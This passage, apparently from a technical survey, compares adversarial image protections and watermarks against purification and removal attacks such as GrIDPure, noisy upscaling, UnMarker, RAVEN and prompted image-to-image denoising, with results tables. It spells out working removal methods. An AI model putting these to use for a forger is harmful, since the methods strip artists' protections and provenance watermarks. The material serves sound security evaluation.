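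Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, addressed both problems with GrIDPure. It cuts a 512-pixel photo into nine overlapping squares of 256 pixels and assembles a tenth from the four corners, so every part of the photo lies in at least two squares. It adds a little noise to each square, denoises it, and averages the overlaps to get a cleaned photo x̃ᵢ. It then blends in some of the previous version,

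xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − γ) · x̃ᵢ + γ · xᵢ,

and repeats the whole process, 20 times by default.

PDM-Pure, from *Pixel is a Barrier*, uses DeepFloyd IF, a much stronger pixel-space model trained on 1.2 billion captioned images. PDM-Pure shrinks the photo to 256 pixels, adds noise, and denoises it with a 64-pixel copy as a guide. Another stage of the model then enlarges the result.

IMPRESS (2023) exploits a side effect of attacking the encoder. When Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes a protected image, the result differs from the input more than it would for a clean image. IMPRESS therefore searches for an image x′, close to the protected one, that survives this round trip:

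minimise ‖D(E(x′)) − x′‖, with x′ within a set distance of the protected image.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) introduced noisy upscaling. The developers of Glaze had already tried compressing protected art with JPEG and then enlarging it with the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, and they reported that the protection survived. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler magnified the JPEG artefacts. It had been trained on images with Gaussian noise instead, so they replaced the compression with noise. Noise and upscaling remove the perturbation only in combination.

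### Style imitation from protected art

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze and Mist attack the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoising network and simulates the forger's training as it computes the perturbation. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth were limited to changing pixel values by 8/255. Glaze limits perceived difference instead. Because its code is closed, the researchers ran the public Windows program, version 1.1.1, at its highest setting.

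The art came from five historical artists, including Edvard Munch and Albrecht Dürer, and five contemporary ones whose work the model was unlikely to have seen much of in training. For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, continuing its training on 18 protected pictures, and then generated images from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on unprotected art by the same artist.

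Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image from each model beside samples of the artist's work. They chose the higher-quality image and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, and the study excluded anyone who answered fewer than 80% of its control questions correctly. The success rate is the share of votes for the image based on protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection makes no difference, while a perfect protection would bring the rate close to zero.

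| Treatment before fine-tuning (votes on quality / style) | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Gaussian noise only | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
| DiffPure | 26.6% / 31.0% | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% |
| IMPRESS++ (an extended IMPRESS) | 32.2% / 28.6% | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
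| Best of the four for each prompt | 56.6% / 52.4% | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

Noisy upscaling did best against all three protections. Hönig and colleagues describe the images from their best methods as indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of unprotected art, which slightly overstates the result for noisy upscaling. Its rates were 39% to 45%, each based on 500 votes, so chance would typically move them by about 2 percentage points if the votes were independent. The true rates are therefore probably below 50%, which means that either some protection remained or the purifier did some damage, though neither would help an artist much.

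The last row favours the forger because the annotators' votes decided which of the four methods counted for each prompt, while the comparison model had only one attempt. Real forgers can also pick their best result, but the rates above 50% don't mean purified art is better training material than unprotected art.

Results varied widely between artists. After noisy upscaling was used on art protected by Mist, the imitation won 12% of the quality votes for one contemporary artist and 66% for another. The model had also struggled to imitate the first artist from unprotected art. Fame made little difference, with average rates of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. Glaze's developers had criticised IMPRESS for working poorly on artists the model did not already know, but noisy upscaling does not have this limitation.

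Glaze was already weak without purification. Its developers' evaluation implied that attackers would succeed at most 10% of the time, well below the 22% and 31% in the table. The two teams used different fine-tuning scripts, and the one from Glaze's developers used an older version of Stable Diffusion, but artists can't control which script or version an attacker uses.

After the user study, Glaze's developers released version 2.0, which they described as much more robust. Hönig and colleagues tested it at the highest setting on the work of one cartoon-style artist. The new perturbations were more visible across the whole picture, yet noisy upscaling removed them and the imitation was almost perfect. An updated Mist gave the same result. The researchers judged both tools by eye and did not repeat the user study. Among watermarks, StegaStamp visibly blurs images but is also more robust, whereas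 Glaze 2.0 became more visible without resisting removal better, at least on this one artist's work. Version 2.1 then targeted the attacks in the paper, but it can't help artists whose pictures are already online with an older protection.

### From imitation to editing

Hönig and colleagues did not test editing. A model fine-tuned on 18 pictures with similar traces of the perturbation may learn to reproduce them, so a weak residue could do more harm there than in a single edit. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* gives some support for this. Its perturbations sometimes reduced the quality of images from MasaCtrl, an editor that needs no fine-tuning, but did more damage to fine-tuned models. But editing is harder for the attacker in that a forged photo of a particular person must keep the same face, whereas style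 imitation can tolerate a redrawn detail. A purifier that permits style imitation probably removes enough of the perturbation for editing, but it might change the photo too much.

*Pixel is a Barrier* tested editing directly on cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits, with a budget of 16/255. The edits were light, with a strength of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the FID between the edits and the clean pictures. Edits of unprotected pictures scored 166, so a purifier succeeds if it lowers the score to about that level.

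| Treatment | AdvDM | PhotoGuard | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 | 372 |
| JPEG, quality 65 | 296 | 359 | 351 |
| AdverseCleaner filter | 243 | 266 | 282 |
| Latent-space diffusion purifier | 300 | 385 | 380 |
| GrIDPure | 200 | 220 | 230 |

GrIDPure removed about three quarters of PhotoGuard's effect. PDM-Pure did better on every protection, and for AdvDM it lowered the score to 161, slightly below the score for unprotected pictures. Example inpainted images also look normal after PDM-Pure. In *BlurGuard*'s experiment on a different set of photos, DiffPure more than halved PhotoGuard's FID. Purification therefore works for editing too, at least when the attacker uses a pixel-space model.

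In the JPEG row, compression removed less than a tenth of the protection's effect, which is surprising because the same quality setting had defeated PhotoGuard on the dog photo. This may be partly because light edits keep more of the input picture, including any distortion the perturbation has caused in the latent. FID is also sensitive to texture and colour that a person judging one dog photo might ignore. Compression evidently purifies images less reliably than the 2023 pictures suggest.

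### Why the purifier's encoder matters

*Pixel is a Barrier* also computed perturbations against pixel-space diffusion models and then used those models to edit the pictures. With a budget of 16/255, the FID of edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 45 to 226, but it barely changed for three pixel-space models (109 to 110, 186 to 188 and 85 to 86). The third pixel-space model also received a small, unperturbed copy of the picture, which may have helped it. Stronger methods, including PhotoGuard's diffusion version, also failed against pixel-space models.

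The paper's explanation is that a pixel-space network receives the perturbation at its original size, mixed with random noise that the network is trained to remove. In a latent diffusion model, the encoder can enlarge the perturbation before it reaches the network.

The regeneration theorem leads to the same expectation, because a purifier needs more noise to hide a perturbation that its encoder amplifies. In the table above, the latent-space purifier removed nothing, and PhotoGuard's score even rose from 375 to 385.

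Hönig and colleagues' results fit this account, although they did not test it. Their version of DiffPure had only moderate success rates. It used Stable Diffusion XL, a latent diffusion model whose developers had retrained the encoder. The upscaler is also a latent diffusion model, but it takes the noisy picture as pixels, alongside the latent it is denoising, so the picture never passes through the encoder that Glaze and Mist attack. This may be why noisy upscaling worked better.

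The theorem explains which type of purifier works, but not why so little noise is enough. In the editing test, GrIDPure used a tenth of the model's noise steps. On the standard noise schedule, that is a standard deviation of about 43 grey levels, compared with a typical change of 10 levels for PhotoGuard. For a 512 by 512 photo, the ratio LΔ/σ is then about 200, far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. PhotoGuard still lost most of its effect, presumably because the diffusion model has learned to generate photographs and does not reproduce the perturbation.

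StegaStamp, a watermark that also changes pixels by about 10 levels, withstood the same amount of noise. In tests by Saberi and colleagues, its detector still worked perfectly after a pixel-space model had applied a tenth of its noise steps. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different pictures and GrIDPure processes each area more than once. But the difference is large, and it is what we would expect if signals with a trained detector survive better than signals without one.

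In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier claim that pixel-space models are safe from attack. They disrupt the features inside the denoising network instead of its final noise estimate, and compute the changes through a separate image encoder and decoder so that the result looks more natural. They report that this disrupts pixel-space editing and withstands common defences. They argue that these models resist changes to individual pixels but remain vulnerable to changes at a perceptual level. Their result is compatible with the theorem, since an alteration that isn't limited pixel by pixel can be larger in total and would then need more noise to hide. But it does mean that the near-zero effects in *Pixel is a Barrier* may not extend beyond the attacks tested there, and that a purifier built on a pixel-space model could become a target.

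### AntiPure's attack on the purifier

The obvious countermeasure is to include the purifier when computing the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tried this with DiffPure, shortening the denoising process to keep the gradients manageable. The resulting perturbations protected less well than ordinary ones and still didn't survive DiffPure.

AntiPure (2025) takes a less direct route. Its developers start from the ideal objective, in which the defender maximises the forger's training loss after purification:

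maximise L_train(Pure(x + δ)), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε.

This requires gradients through every step of the purifier. Tracking only five denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte model took up to 25 gigabytes of memory. The defender could instead make the purifier leave the protected photo unchanged, so that an ordinary protection survives, or make it change the photo as much as possible:

maximise ‖Pure(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖.

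AntiPure follows the second approach. In its tests, purifying a clean and a protected photo 100 times each produced random differences between outputs that were far larger than the original difference between the two photos. Adding more noise also made the two groups of outputs harder to separate. A defender can hardly steer such a random process towards one precise pattern, but might still make its results worse.

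The developers give three reasons why even this is difficult:

- A pixel-space purifier has no encoder to attack. Inside its denoising network, the disturbance grows through part of the later layers and then shrinks again before the output.
- The purifier does no training on the protected photos. A perturbation can teach a fine-tuned model something false, but it can't alter what the purifier has already learned about clean photos.
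- Purification uses only the last, least noisy steps of a diffusion model. The earlier steps settle the coarse structure of a picture, so an attack on the purifier can affect little except fine detail.

AntiPure therefore aims at fine detail. At randomly chosen noise steps, it maximises

L_noise + 0.5 · e^(α − 1) · L_freq + 0.5 · e^(L_step),

where α is the share of the photo's power left at that step. L_noise is the denoising network's error. L_freq measures the finest patterns in small patches of the clean photo that the network predicts, so raising it makes the purifier produce grain. The last term compares the network's noise estimates n̂ for the correct step t and for a wrong step t′:

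L_step = −‖n̂(x_t, t′) − n̂(x_t, t)‖².

It is highest when the two estimates agree, which means the network no longer adjusts its work to the amount of noise present.

The main test used photos of 50 people from each of two face collections. The developers purified the protected photos with GrIDPure, used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on them, and generated new pictures of each person. A face-recognition network then scored how closely the new faces resembled the real ones. On the first collection, the similarity was 0.611 for AntiPure and 0.642 for Anti-DreamBooth, the next best protection. On the second, it was 0.548 for AntiPure and 0.592 for AdvDM. The FID scores were nearly tied, at 81.2 against 78.8 on the first collection and 90.8 against 90.3 on the second.

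These comparisons used 40 rounds of GrIDPure's cycle. The developers also varied the number of rounds on the first collection, with slightly different settings. For clean photos without purification, the FID was 37.4 and the similarity was 0.694.

| GrIDPure cycles | FID, Anti-DreamBooth | FID, AntiPure | Face similarity, Anti-DreamBooth | Face similarity, AntiPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 124.6 | 54.5 | 0.602 | 0.636 |
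| 20 | 84.8 | 60.0 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| 30 | 81.2 | 68.8 | 0.647 | 0.608 |
| 40 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

AntiPure protects better the more the forger purifies, which the AntiPure paper presents as a strength. But a forger who can look at the results will stop after ten cycles. At the forger's best setting for each protection, the FID is 54.5 for AntiPure and 77.3 for Anti-DreamBooth, so AntiPure protects less on this measure. It does very slightly better on face similarity, at 0.636 against 0.647. AntiPure also targets only the purifier, so it may do little against someone who skips purification. The paper therefore recommends adding it to ordinary protections.

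The AntiPure paper does not expect its method to hide a person's identity after purification. The remaining artefacts, mostly speckles and odd textures on the face, are supposed to let people recognise the picture as a fake. This is a more modest goal than preventing the forgery, and closer to what a watermark does.

The developers measured AntiPure's protection only against GrIDPure, with full access to the model inside it. Noisy upscaling and PDM-Pure use different models and might remove the grain. AntiPure's reliance on fine patterns also goes against the power-spectrum rule and could make it vulnerable to compression. Its scores were worse on the face collection that the developers stored as JPEG files, which they attribute to the compression. However, cropping and enlarging the photos strengthened the artefacts. The 2026 benchmark by Tang and Bharati includes DiffPure and IMPRESS as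 separate stress tests, but its four protections all date from 2023 and do not include AntiPure.

### What purification costs in image quality

The simplest form of DiffPure degrades images considerably. Zhao and colleagues compared purified pictures with the clean originals and measured a PSNR of 23.2 dB after 50 noise steps and 22.2 dB after 100. A PSNR of 22.2 dB corresponds to a typical change of 20 grey levels, about twice what PhotoGuard adds. After 50 steps, AdvDM still impaired fine-tuning on faces, giving an FID of 193. After 100 steps, the FID fell to 118, close to the 120 that one common fine-tuning method gave on clean faces.

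GrIDPure gets nearly the same result (121) at 30.6 dB, a typical change of 7.5 levels. A purified picture can therefore be closer to the original than a photo protected by PhotoGuard at its usual budget, which measures about 28 dB. But GrIDPure can also remove the brush texture of oil paintings along with the perturbation, and *Pixel is a Barrier* reports visible lines between GrIDPure's squares. PDM-Pure avoids the lines, but it works at 256 pixels, so larger photos can lose detail unless the attacker processes them in patches.

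Hönig and colleagues asked people whether noisy upscaling degrades images. They applied it to two unprotected works by each of six artists and showed people each result beside the original. The processed versions received 50% of the votes for quality and 48.3% for style. If five people judged each pair, as in the rest of the study, that is 30 and 29 votes out of 60. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate loss of quality, but it does rule out a severe one.

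Purifying a picture also takes the attacker little time. Noisy upscaling took under four minutes per picture on a workstation graphics card, and GrIDPure took about two on an older data-centre card, whereas Anti-DreamBooth needed 29 minutes to protect one. The attacker has to purify each photo only once because, as Zhao and colleagues observe of their purifier, EditorClean, anyone can then edit a successfully purified photo without restriction.

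A portrait can look good but no longer resemble the person. The closest evidence comes from the AntiPure experiments. After 30 cycles of GrIDPure on photos protected by Anti-DreamBooth, the imitations had a face similarity of 0.647, compared with 0.694 for imitations based on clean photos. The purifier's damage and the leftover perturbation together reduced similarity by about 7%.

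## Stronger and more semantic changes to the image

Noisy upscaling and GrIDPure remove most of the effect of perturbations that people can barely see. A defender could make the perturbation stronger and accept a more visible change to the photo. Engineers have made the same trade-off with watermarks, and have also tried changing what the picture shows instead of adding a pattern to it.

### Watermarking as a game

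*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) treats watermarking as a game. An embedder hides a message in an image, changing it by a mean squared error of at most D1. An attacker then changes the marked image by at most D2 to try to make the message unreadable. In the version that Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2003) describe, both players know each other's strategy and the statistics of the image, but the attacker lacks the secret key. The hiding capacity is the number of bits per image value that the embedder can convey despite the best attack.

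If the attacker adds Gaussian noise, the capacity is

C = ½ · log₂(1 + D1/D2) bits per value.

The image's own strength does not appear in the formula because the embedder knows the image and can choose a pattern that allows for it, so the image doesn't act as extra noise. O'Sullivan and Moulin found that in the Gaussian case the capacity is the same whether or not the decoder has the original image.

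Suppose the watermark typically changes each value by 1 grey level and the attacker adds noise of 10 levels. D2 is then 100 times D1, and the capacity C is ½ · log₂(1.01), or about 0.0072 bits per value. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, so it can still carry about 5,600 bits, and a 32-bit message needs less than 1% of that. Reducing the capacity to 32 bits would take noise of about 133 grey levels, which would leave hardly any of the picture visible.

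In this model, the capacity of watermarks this faint is nearly proportional to D1/D2. Doubling D1 makes the watermark more visible, lowering PSNR by 3 dB, and either doubles the number of bits it can carry or lets the same message survive twice as much distortion.

Real photographs give the attacker better options than adding noise. Many of the fine patterns in a photo are weaker than 10 grey levels, especially in smooth areas, so an attacker allowed to make changes of that size can erase them, along with any watermark they carry. The formula therefore overstates how much a photo can hold. Mean squared error is also a poor measure of visible damage. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by two pixels hardly changes how it looks but produces a large error, so an attacker who shifts image content can damage the watermark more than the game accounts for.

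### Why protections can't rely on this result

Only a decoder with the key can read the 5,600 bits. A protection has no decoder, so it gains almost nothing from a trace too weak to disturb the editor.

Purifiers also need far less than 100 times the defender's distortion. GrIDPure returned photos to within about 7.5 grey levels of the originals, while PhotoGuard's perturbation is about 10 levels. If those two differences are unrelated, purification changes a protected photo by about 12 levels, so D2 is only 1.6 times D1. A watermark with PhotoGuard's amplitude could carry over 270,000 bits through Gaussian noise of that strength, yet GrIDPure removed about three quarters of PhotoGuard's effect on editing. The comparison is loose because GrIDPure rebuilds the photo rather than just adding noise, but the gap is very large.

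### Tree-Ring's change to the starting noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts the watermark into the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. The model's owner takes the Fourier transform of the noise and overwrites a disc of low frequencies at its centre with a secret key. In one version, the key is a set of rings, each with a single value, so it looks the same after a rotation. The owner draws these values from a normal distribution to keep the result close to ordinary noise. The model then generates the picture as usual.

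To check a picture, the owner runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise x′_T, which works without knowing the prompt. The detector then measures the average distance from the key k over the disc M:

d = (1/|M|) · Σ |kᵢ − F(x′_T)ᵢ|, summed over the positions i in M.

F is the Fourier transform, and a small d means the watermark is present.

The watermark key slightly affects the layout of the generated scene. Without it, the same prompt and random seed would have produced a somewhat different image, so an attacker has no nearly identical unmarked version to recover. The distance Δ in the regeneration theorem is therefore large, so the theorem guarantees little. A regenerator that reproduces the scene faithfully also tends to reproduce the layout that carries the watermark.

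Tree-Ring doesn't only change an image's content, though. Inverting many marked images and averaging the results revealed a faint ripple pattern that they all share, and *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) used this pattern to remove and forge the watermark.

A person who protects a holiday photo can't use Tree-Ring's approach. Someone watermarking an image with Tree-Ring has no particular picture to preserve, so any scene that fits the prompt will do. A protected photo must still show the same people in the same place, and a purifier that recovers its natural version produces the image the forger wants.

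### Attacks on semantic watermarks

Kassis and Hengartner (2024) observe in *UnMarker* that a detector must rely on some property it can measure in every image. They argue that pixel values and the phases of the frequencies, which determine where edges fall, depend too much on the content, leaving only the strength of each frequency. They expect ordinary watermarks to use high frequencies and semantic ones to use low frequencies, and they count StegaStamp as semantic because it visibly alters textures.

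The UnMarker attack needs neither the detector nor any knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It first crops the image by 10%, then changes individual pixels to alter the image's Fourier transform as much as possible, within a limit on how different the image looks. This mostly disturbs high frequencies. To disturb low frequencies, the attack learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel, which concentrates the damage where people are least likely to notice it.

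The table shows how often detectors still found each of three watermarks in *UnMarker*'s tests, with 100 images per watermark. Stable Signature is an ordinary watermark that a generator adds to every image it makes.

| Stages applied | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crop only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crop and high-frequency stage | 4% | 100% | 99% |
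| Crop and low-frequency stage | 100% | 43% | 55% |
| Both frequency stages, no crop | 9% | 59% | 98% |
| All three | 4% | 43% | 40% |

The high-frequency stage removes Stable Signature and barely affects the other two, as Kassis and Hengartner expected. But Tree-Ring survives both frequency stages unless the attacker also crops the image. The crop alone lowers Tree-Ring's detection score from 0.022 to 0.0155, which removes about four fifths of its margin above the threshold of 0.0141. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026) found the same dependence, with detection at 96% without a crop and 18% with one. Much of Tree-Ring's weakness is therefore the alignment problem that StirMark exposed in the 1990s.

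Kassis and Hengartner consider a watermark defeated once detection falls below 50%, because a coin toss would catch as many fakes. This standard is too generous to the attacker. A coin toss would also flag half of all genuine images, while Tree-Ring's threshold allowed only 2% false alarms. A detector that finds 40% of marked images at that false alarm rate still provides strong evidence when it flags an image.

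A later attack, *RAVEN* (Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar, 2026), leaves much less of the watermark. It uses a pretrained diffusion model to redraw the picture as if the camera had moved slightly, with shifts of 8 to 40 pixels. The scene stays the same, but its details no longer line up with the original. Shamshad and colleagues tested the attack against six semantic watermarks on images generated from 1,001 prompts, at a 1% false alarm rate. One of the six was RingID, a more robust relative of Tree-Ring.

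| Attack | Tree-Ring detected | RingID detected | Average of six semantic watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 43.4% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Diffusion regeneration | 45.4% | 100% | 86.9% |
| UnMarker | 3.1% | 26.5% | 8.1% |
| RAVEN | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

RAVEN brings detection close to the false alarm rate and takes about 6 seconds per image, compared with 5 minutes for UnMarker. After RAVEN, the decoder read 58% of StegaStamp's message bits correctly, compared with 86% after diffusion regeneration. Chance is 50%, and the detector in *UnMarker*'s tests required 63%. UnMarker left 3% of Tree-Ring watermarks detectable in these tests, compared with 40% in *UnMarker*'s own tests. These tests used different images and a stricter limit on false alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

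Changing the content made watermarks more robust to compression and regeneration, as the high figures in the first two rows show, but it did not help against attackers who also moved the content. Shamshad and colleagues suggest training watermarks to survive changes of viewpoint, which would extend the old remedy for cropping and rotation.

In *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, Iqbal (2026) put both StegaStamp and HiDDeN, an early neural watermark that mostly uses high frequencies, into one image. When Iqbal applied only one of UnMarker's frequency stages, one watermark remained readable. Applying both stages in sequence removed both watermarks but damaged the image more. The full version of UnMarker already runs both stages, so adding a second watermark makes removal more damaging but doesn't prevent it.

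### What a larger budget buys for protections

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight protections at four budgets. They protected four photos of each of 50 people and used DreamBooth to fine-tune a model on them, so the test concerns imitation rather than editing. The table gives the FID of the resulting pictures, where a high value means strong protection. The SimAC protection selects the noise steps and image features that matter most for a person's identity.

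| Budget | PhotoGuard | Mist | SimAC | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4/255 | 266 | 285 | 324 | 283 |
| 8/255 | 355 | 376 | 356 | 351 |
| 12/255 | 407 | 417 | 377 | 395 |
| 16/255 | 422 | 439 | 393 | 416 |

This report uses 199.9 as the score without protection, which comes from Ye and colleagues' main comparison. Their table of results by budget lists that score as 283, but 283 is the average of the eight results at 4/255.

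Each increase in the budget adds less than the one before. On average, the first 4 grey levels add 83 points, the next 4 add 68, and the last two steps add 43 and 21. SimAC reaches almost two thirds of its full effect at 4/255, where its protected photos have a PSNR of 39.2 dB, about the same as images with the DwtDctSvd watermark. At 16/255, the PSNR drops to 28.1 dB. On LIQE, a neural rating of picture quality whose scale starts at 1, imitations based on clean photos scored 2.92. SimAC already lowered this to 1.15 at the smallest budget, so a larger budget could hardly lower the score further.

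A larger perturbation budget may still help even where FID levels off. FID may stop rising once the pictures no longer resemble the person, even if the perturbation keeps getting stronger, and a stronger perturbation might leave more behind after purification. Ye and colleagues did not purify the photos, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

The closest evidence comes from *BlurGuard*'s editing tests. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255, which quadruples its power, increased the FID after purification by only 28% for BlurGuard and 18% for AdvDM. Glaze 2.0's more visible perturbations didn't stop noisy upscaling either.

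Better design can strengthen a protection without making it more visible. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a generator to produce the perturbation in a single pass. The forger's model scored less than half as high on the paper's measure of face imitation as it did against the strongest competing protection. The paper does not attribute any of this lead to a more visible perturbation.

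### Making the editor see something else

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* applies the idea of a semantic signal to protections. It describes a single perturbation that anyone can add to any photo, meant to make the editor treat the photo as a picture of something else, such as a tiger.

They target the editor's cross-attention layers, where the words of a prompt influence each part of the picture. Let A(x, t) be the combined output of these layers for picture x and prompt t. The perturbation δ minimises

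‖A(x + δ, "tiger") − A(x_tiger, "tiger")‖² − ‖A(x + δ, t) − A(x, t)‖²,

averaged over 10,000 training pictures. Here x_tiger is a picture of a tiger and t describes the real content of x. The first term makes the photo resemble a tiger to the network, and the second moves it away from its own content. In the developers' examples, the editor produced content like the target even with an empty prompt.

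This is a different kind of semantic change from Tree-Ring's. To a person, the protected photo still shows a dog, because no pixel value changes by more than 10 grey levels. The tiger appears only in the network's representation of the photo, and a purifier that restores the natural photo can remove it.

The developers describe their budget of 10/255 as stricter than the 16/255 they gave PhotoGuard, but the perturbations are similar in size because the shared perturbation uses more of its budget. The protected photos have a PSNR of 29.4 dB for semantic injection and 28.7 dB for PhotoGuard's encoder version, which correspond to typical changes of 8.6 and 9.4 levels.

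They then purified the protected photos and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how similar each photo is to its edit, as measured by the image-recognition model CLIP. A lower score means the edit kept less of the original. Photos that were neither protected nor purified scored 0.744. Conditional DiffPure is a version of DiffPure that uses a description of the photo to guide the reconstruction.

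| Purifier | PhotoGuard (encoder) | PhotoGuard (diffusion) | Semantic injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.677 | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| Conditional DiffPure | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.683 |
| JPEG | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.698 |
| GrIDPure | 0.719 | 0.711 | 0.717 |
| Noisy upscaling | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Semantic injection does best after conditional DiffPure, but it trails PhotoGuard's diffusion version after JPEG and GrIDPure and ties with it after noisy upscaling. It keeps 38% of its original effect after GrIDPure and 30% after noisy upscaling. On LPIPS, it leads more clearly after noisy upscaling, scoring 0.427 against 0.400 for PhotoGuard's encoder version.

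Even the remaining 30% may not be due to protection. The developers tested five protections, whose similarity scores ranged from 0.662 to 0.705 before purification and from 0.723 to 0.729 after noisy upscaling. Such different perturbations are unlikely to leave such similar traces, so the purifier itself probably accounts for much of the remaining gap to 0.744. Like *BlurGuard*'s experiment, this one has no control with purified, unprotected photos.

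They also varied the budget, without purification. Raising it from 8/255 to 16/255 doubled the typical change from 6.9 to 13.9 grey levels and lowered the similarity score from 0.681 to 0.658, which made the drop from 0.744 about a third larger. In a study with 20 people, the average rating for disrupting edits rose from 3.9 out of 5 at 10/255 to 4.2 at 16/255, while the share of votes for the perturbation being conspicuous rose from 38% to 47%. PhotoGuard's encoder version scored 2.5 for disruption, so people saw a bigger difference between the methods than between the budgets.

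Semantic injection can fail when the photo already resembles the target, such as a photo of a bear protected with the tiger perturbation. And if many people use the same perturbation, an attacker could average their photos to estimate it, much as averaging exposed Tree-Ring's ripple. The developers point out that they can train many different perturbations for the same target, but this would help only if users don't all choose the same one.

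Protections therefore don't seem to gain from added strength the way watermarks do. In the capacity game, quadrupling a faint watermark's power lets it carry about four times as many bits. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the average effect by only 43%, and the gains in *BlurGuard*'s purified photos were smaller still. Raising the amplitude alone adds little to a protection beyond about 8/255, although nobody can be sure how much of that gain survives purification until someone repeats a full budget sweep on purified photos, with unprotected ones as a control.

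## One removal method tested on both watermarks and protections

Researchers usually test watermarks and protections with different attacks on different images, so it is hard to tell which survive better. Xavier Pleimling, Sifat Muhammad Abdullah and colleagues ran the same attack on both in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026). They gave each image to an ordinary image-to-image model, which redraws a picture according to a text prompt, and prompted it to remove the noise. Their eight case studies cover six schemes, because three of them use Mist.

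### Asking a model to denoise a picture

The attacker doesn't need to know how the scheme works or train anything. The prompt is a plain instruction such as "Denoise the image" or "Smoothen the image". Some models also accept a negative prompt describing what to avoid, such as "Add noise to the image". For diffusion models, a strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise the model adds to the image before redrawing it.

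Four of the five models are open latent diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.9 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2 billion), the refiner of Stable Diffusion XL (6.6 billion) and FLUX.1 dev (12 billion). The fifth is GPT-4o's image generator, whose architecture OpenAI has not published. The researchers used it only on selected images because of its price, spending about $73 in total.

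With the open models, this is essentially Zhao and colleagues' regeneration attack plus a prompt. When Pleimling and colleagues left out the prompt, the detection rates of PRC, VINE and SIREN changed by less than 6 percentage points for the three Stable Diffusion models, so regeneration accounts for most of the removal. The prompt matters much more for FLUX, where leaving it out raised detection of SIREN from 1.6% to 47.2% and of PRC from 25.8% to 42.0%.

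The researchers tried eight prompt combinations and reported the best one for each scheme. They also chose a different strength for each, from 0.025 for UnGANable to 0.45 for Tree-Ring. On UnGANable, Stable Diffusion 3's success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt. The watermark figures therefore somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do, because attackers usually can't query the detector to find the best settings.

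### How the new schemes work

*UnGANable* (2022) protects faces against editing with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. To edit a real face, the attacker first searches for a code that reproduces it and then changes the code. UnGANable adds a perturbation to the photo so that the attacker instead finds a code that produces someone who looks different.

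SIREN lets the owner of some pictures check whether anyone has trained a model on them. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that ordinary watermarks work poorly for this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on watermarked pictures of a dog, and the model soon drew the dog well but did not reproduce the watermarks. Decoders read about half of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. SIREN therefore adds a faint "coating" that the model treats as relevant to the subject it is learning, and a trained extractor then checks the model's output for it. Unlike Mist, SIREN doesn't stop people with permission from training on the pictures.

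The PRC watermark, like Tree-Ring, is in the random noise from which a diffusion model generates a picture. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, set each value of this noise to

zᵢ = cᵢ · |yᵢ|,

where yᵢ is ordinary Gaussian noise and cᵢ is +1 or −1. A pseudorandom error-correcting code (PRC) supplies the signs. They look random to anyone without the key, but the key contains many checks on small groups of signs, and a watermarked image passes more of these checks than chance would allow. The detector runs the diffusion process backwards, reads the signs and applies the checks, which still work when many of the signs are wrong.

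Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unmarked images. It learned to recognise all the other watermarks they tested, but on new images it did no better than chance at detecting PRC. None of their removal attacks brought PRC detection below 99% without substantially degrading the images. However, they assumed the attacker's image generator would be weaker than the one that made the images. They generated their images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and attackers can now download much stronger models.

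### Results for the six schemes

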